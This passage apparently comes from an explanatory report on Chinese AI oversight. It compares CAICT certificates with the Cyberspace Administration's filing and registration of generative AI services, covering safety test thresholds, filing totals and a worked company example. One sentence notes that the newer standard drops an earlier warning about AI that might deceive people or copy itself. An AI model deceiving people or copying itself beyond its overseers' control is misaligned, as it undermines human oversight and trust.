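| Spark 4.0 Ultra (iFlytek) | 19 | 64 | 41 |

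GPT-5 ranked first and Spark 4.0 Ultra ranked last. Spark had led Xinhua's ranking two years earlier, but that ranking tested a different version with different questions. The results therefore do not contradict each other, but they show that an old first place is a poor guide to later rankings.

Baidu's two models scored 14 points apart, and the better one tied with Alibaba's. For a buyer worried about hallucination, the choice of version could matter more than the choice between these two companies, and knowing only that Baidu passed would not help the buyer choose a version.

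The Hong Kong test covers only hallucination. 蒋 and colleagues give sample questions but not the total number, so it is hard to say whether a gap of two or three points means anything. SenseTime's 4+ from CAICT was for multimodal ability, so its score of 59 does not undermine that rating.

A newer test from the same team is closer to CAICT's multimodal assessment. In *多模态大模型图像理解能力年度报告（2026）*, 蒋, 鲁 and colleagues (2026) compared 28 models on recognising images, reasoning about them, judging their aesthetic quality and handling them safely. Chinese models did especially well on safety and compliance in Chinese-language settings. High performance and high safety did not always go together.

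### What a buyer learns from a pass

The announcements for the six products in the table don't show how hard CAICT's assessments are to pass. None gives the number of applicants or failures, or whether the product passed at the first attempt, and companies that fail have no reason to announce it. A pass would be a real distinction if nine of 90 applicants succeeded, but if nine of ten did, either the test was easy or the applicants were unusually good.

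Claims to be first need the same caution. DingTalk called itself the only application with a Trusted AI Cloud certificate, but CAICT had only just announced the first round of results. Tianyi Cloud was among the first cloud providers to pass its three tests. SenseTime's claim is stronger because it concerns the top level and not just a pass, but it also comes from a first round, and SenseTime does not say how many models took part. Being first may only mean that a company applied early, and CAICT keeps adding assessments in which companies can claim to be first.

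On 19 November 2026, CAICT's AI institute warned that some organisations were posing as CAICT to sell data quality assessments. According to 澎湃新闻's *中国信通院人工智能研究所：个别机构假借名义开展AI数据质量评估技术服务* (2026), these organisations linked the service to qualifications for sending data abroad or to recording data as an asset in company accounts. CAICT said it had authorised no other organisation to carry out the assessments.

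Buyers can use the warning to recognise a false offer, although it concerns datasets rather than certificates for models. CAICT's data quality assessment usually takes four to six weeks and follows published standards, including the industry standard YD/T 6486-2025. CAICT said it does not promise a particular result or obtain qualifications for its clients, so a seller who guarantees either is not offering CAICT's service.

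## How the certificates relate to the Cyberspace Administration's filing rules

The CAC requires this filing (备案) under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The CAC, MIIT and five other government bodies issued the Measures on 10 July 2023, effective 15 August.

### Which services the Measures cover

Article 2 applies the Measures to services that offer generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. The Measures do not cover models that a company is still developing or tools that only its own staff use. The April 2023 draft did not contain these exemptions. 段志超, 蔡克蒙 and 金今 (2023) wrote in *平衡与发展*, an analysis for the law firm Han Kun, that the change greatly reduced the compliance burden on model developers and reassured companies that wanted to use generative AI for their own work.

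Article 17 applies to a smaller group of services, those with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation", meaning they could sway public opinion or move people to act together. Their providers must carry out a safety assessment and file their algorithms. A general chatbot open to anyone is an obvious candidate. The wording is vague enough that the provider of a narrow product may have to ask the regulator whether the article applies.

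Article 17 of the Measures mentions the existing algorithm filing but not a separate filing for generative AI services. The CAC runs that separate procedure, often called large model filing, as part of implementing the Measures.

On 31 July 2023, before the Measures took effect, a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* by 解石坡 and 赵攀 (2023), also of Han Kun. The operator told developers that they lacked the licences to operate in China, including one from MIIT. A CAICT certificate would not have helped them, because it is not a ministry licence.

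### From the safety assessment to the published list

Guangzhou's city government describes the procedure in a guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*:

1. The provider gets the filing form from the cyberspace office of its province.
2. It assesses its own service, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
3. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
4. The provincial office checks the documents and runs its own safety tests. If it finds problems, the provider revises the documents or the model and tries again.
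5. The CAC reviews the documents a second time and carries out a technical review. A service that passes gets a filing number. One that fails has to file again from the start.
6. The CAC adds the service to the list on its website.

The main documents are the form, the safety assessment report, the service agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for annotating training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. The provider also supplies two test accounts, one with its additional content filters on and one with them off, so examiners can see whether the model itself avoids harmful answers or a filter catches them.

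Provincial offices publish their own instructions. Shanghai's office published its instructions in the *Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* on 30 April 2024, according to Mok (2024).

### Algorithm filing and registration

A 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms introduced algorithm filing. The provider uses a CAC website to submit a self-assessment of the algorithm and a description for publication. It has to do this within ten working days after the service starts, whereas large model filing comes before the launch. A 2023 regulation on "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates text, speech, music or images, extends algorithm filing to companies that supply the technology as well as those that run the service, as 解石坡, 任正奇 and 周浪西 (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. A public chatbot can therefore need both filings, and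 an algorithm filing number does not show that it has completed the large model filing.

*Registration* (登记) is a simpler procedure for applications that directly use a model someone else has filed, usually through an API (a connection that lets one program call another). The local cyberspace office handles registration and issues a different number (上线编号). The applicant does not submit a safety assessment report.

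The guides differ on which other documents applicants need. Guangzhou asks for much the same set as for a filing, while *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南* (2026), an unofficial guide from 智情日参, lists only information about the provider and the model it uses. An applicant should follow its own province's instructions.

English-language reports often use "registered" for both procedures. A company that says its AI is registered with the CAC may have filed its own model or built an application on someone else's.

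### The tests behind a filing

The safety assessment now follows GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It replaced TC260-003 as the main yardstick but kept almost all of its figures. TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), is a technical document from TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards.

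| Item | Minimum size or sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample, no fixed size | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Blocked keywords | 10,000 | Weekly updates |
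| Questions on 31 safety risks | 2,000 in the bank, 1,000 drawn for a test | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 in the bank, 300 drawn | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 in the bank, 300 drawn | At most 5% refused |

The 2025 standard applies the 4,000-item sample separately to text, images, audio and video. Providers should update all three question banks at least once a month.

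Eight of the 31 risks concern content that violates China's "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, apply to services that need greater care, such as medical information.

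The questions a model should answer cover China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", and subjects such as gender and health. A model that refused everything politically sensitive would fail this part. The provider has to train the model to answer many such questions without producing content on the risk list, which is harder than blocking a few words.

Of the figures in the table, only the 5% limit for data sources and the 90% pass rate for answers are in the main text of the 2025 standard. The rest are in an appendix marked "for reference". In TC260-003, the pass rates and refusal rates were requirements, while the sizes of the keyword list and question banks were recommendations. Like other GB/T standards, the 2025 standard is voluntary, but it is meant to support filing and registration, so a provider that ignored the appendix would risk objections from its provincial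 office.

A model could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still meet the 90% pass rate. The rate is stricter than it sounds, though, because it applies to the model's raw output, before any filter removes an answer.

Using an average score is a bigger weakness. A provider needs to include only 20 privacy questions in a bank of 2,000, so a random draw of 1,000 would contain about ten. The model could fail all ten and lose only one percentage point.

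Neither document sets a maximum success rate for jailbreaks or other attacks. The 2025 standard requires providers to monitor for malicious inputs, but a buyer cannot learn from a filing how often such attacks work. CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark addresses attack success rates more directly.

### Filing and certificate compared

| | CAC filing | CAICT certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory for covered public services | Voluntary |
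| Object tested | A public service, including its model, training data and safeguards | A named product, which may be a model, an application or a machine |
| Main risks | Prohibited political and other content, discrimination, violations of rights | Depends on the standard, and some tests cover only capability or service quality |
| Assessor | The provider or an outside firm it hires, then the provincial office and the CAC | CAICT |
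| Result | A filing number and an entry on the CAC's list | A certificate, sometimes with a level |
| Consequence of failure | The service cannot lawfully open, and the provider must correct the problem and reapply | No certificate, but no legal bar to opening |

A provider can complete a filing for a chatbot that is poor at mathematics, so a filing does not measure quality. A model with a high CAICT level may still have no filing. The two processes can also test different versions of the same product, so a buyer who needs both can compare the model name and version on the certificate with those on the CAC's list.

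### Whether a certificate helps with a filing

CAICT announced its first pass, for 360's model, on 12 June 2023, four weeks before the government issued the Measures, so the pass was not a response to them. The April draft was already public, so the coming rules may have influenced CAICT and 360. But CAICT tested only capabilities, not the content risks that now dominate the filing tests.

A certificate has no formal role in the current procedure either. Neither Guangzhou's guide nor 智情日参's lists a third-party certificate among the filing documents.

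A provider could still attach CAICT's results as evidence. Under TC260-003, an assessment must give a result for every provision and "sufficient supporting materials" for each one the service meets. A detailed CAICT report on software vulnerabilities could support one of those results. The certificate alone would be of little use because it does not show the test data or scores. No public record shows an applicant using CAICT's results this way.

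CAICT could also act as an outside assessor. TC260-003 allows a provider to assess itself or hire a third party. If the provider assesses itself, its legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment must sign the report. The 2025 standard does not repeat the choice between self-assessment and a third party, but it is intended partly for third-party evaluation institutions.

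Companies pay for this work. Hangzhou reimburses them up to 500,000 yuan for model evaluation and related work after a successful filing, according to 智情日参.

Shanghai's cyberspace office also sought a contractor, in a procurement document titled *互联网新技术新应用安全评估专项*, for a project running to 20 November 2026. The contractor would carry out at least 28 safety assessments of internet services, including generative AI. It would also answer applicants' questions by telephone and help them complete their filing documents. The document is evidence that contractors can influence filings, but it does not name a supplier, so it does not show that CAICT is one of them.

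CAICT is not among the listed drafters of GB/T 45654-2025 or TC260-003. CESI, MIIT's other standards institute, is listed first for both. But all four vice-chair organizations in CAICT's large model working group helped draft the 2025 standard, with Huawei taking part through its cloud company. Qihoo 360 also helped draft it. This overlap may make CAICT's assessment and the filing system more alike over time, but it does not make a pass in one count in the other.

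The closest official connection is that MIIT helped issue the Measures, but this gives CAICT no power over filings. A consultant who sells a CAICT certificate as a shortcut to a filing should be able to name the filing document it replaces. CAICT warned about impostors in November 2026, so such offers are worth checking with both CAICT and the Cyberspace Administration.

### Filing totals and recent rule changes

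By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed registration, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) give earlier totals, and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives the August figures.

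| Date | Filed | Registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | Not reported |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Subtracting the 330 new registrations MLex reported for 2025 from its total for that year gives the 105 registrations for 2024. In the first ten months of 2026, registrations grew by 520 and filings by 497, so more companies are now building on models that others have filed than are filing their own.

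Beijing had 325 filings by 28 October, about a quarter of the national total, according to 千龙网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). The totals count services, so they do not show how many different models are in use.

GB/T 45654-2025 changed several rules in the older TC260-003. TC260-003 required anyone who built a service on another company's foundation model to use a filed one. The 2025 standard has no such clause, although registration is still open only to applications that use a filed model. TC260-003 also required providers to act, for example by suspending service, when a user entered prohibited content three times in a row or five times in a day. Providers now set and publish their own limits.

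The new standard also omits a warning to providers about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help create biological or chemical weapons. This was the part of the document closest to international concerns about losing control of AI, but it had no test attached, so removing it did not affect the pass rates.

Under new requirements for models that run on a phone or other device, the provider must be able to update the model's safety settings when the device goes online, and the device must keep safety logs. The CAC has begun to identify such services in its announcements, listing seven phone services in July and August 2026 and three in September and October. The latest group of filings also includes a service for "anthropomorphic interaction", in which software imitates a person. New measures on these services came out in 2026.

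Once an application is online, its operator must display the model's name and the filing or registration number, either prominently or on the product's information page. Buyers can check the number against the published lists. Under separate measures issued in March 2025, the operator must also label AI-generated content.

### A firm with a chatbot and an internal tool

Suppose a health information company in Guangzhou has a chatbot that answers health questions from the public and an internal tool that summarises documents for employees.

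If the chatbot runs on the company's own model and Article 17 applies, the company must complete a large model filing before launch. It needs everything on Guangzhou's list, including the safety assessment report and both test accounts. Because the service gives medical information, the company must also have safeguards suited to that use, and the tests on inaccurate and unhelpful content matter more.

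The company also needs an algorithm filing, for which it submits a signed commitment, a statement of how it handles its responsibility for algorithm safety, a self-assessment and the text for publication.

If the chatbot instead uses a filed model from Alibaba or another supplier through an API, the company can apply for registration, which does not require a safety assessment report. The company must still file its algorithm if the algorithm rules cover the service. If the supplier's model has no filing, the company cannot register. If the company has retrained a filed model on its own medical data, it may no longer be using that model "directly", so it should ask the provincial office which procedure applies.

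The internal tool needs no filing or registration while only employees use it. China's data security and personal information laws still apply, which matters if the documents contain patient records. If the company opens the tool to patients, it becomes a public service, and the company has to check Article 17 again before launch.

The company does not need a CAICT certificate for either product. It might want one for the internal tool if it plans to sell the software to hospitals, which may ask for independent test results. For the chatbot, it would make sense to pay for the filing first, since a certificate has little commercial value if the service cannot launch.
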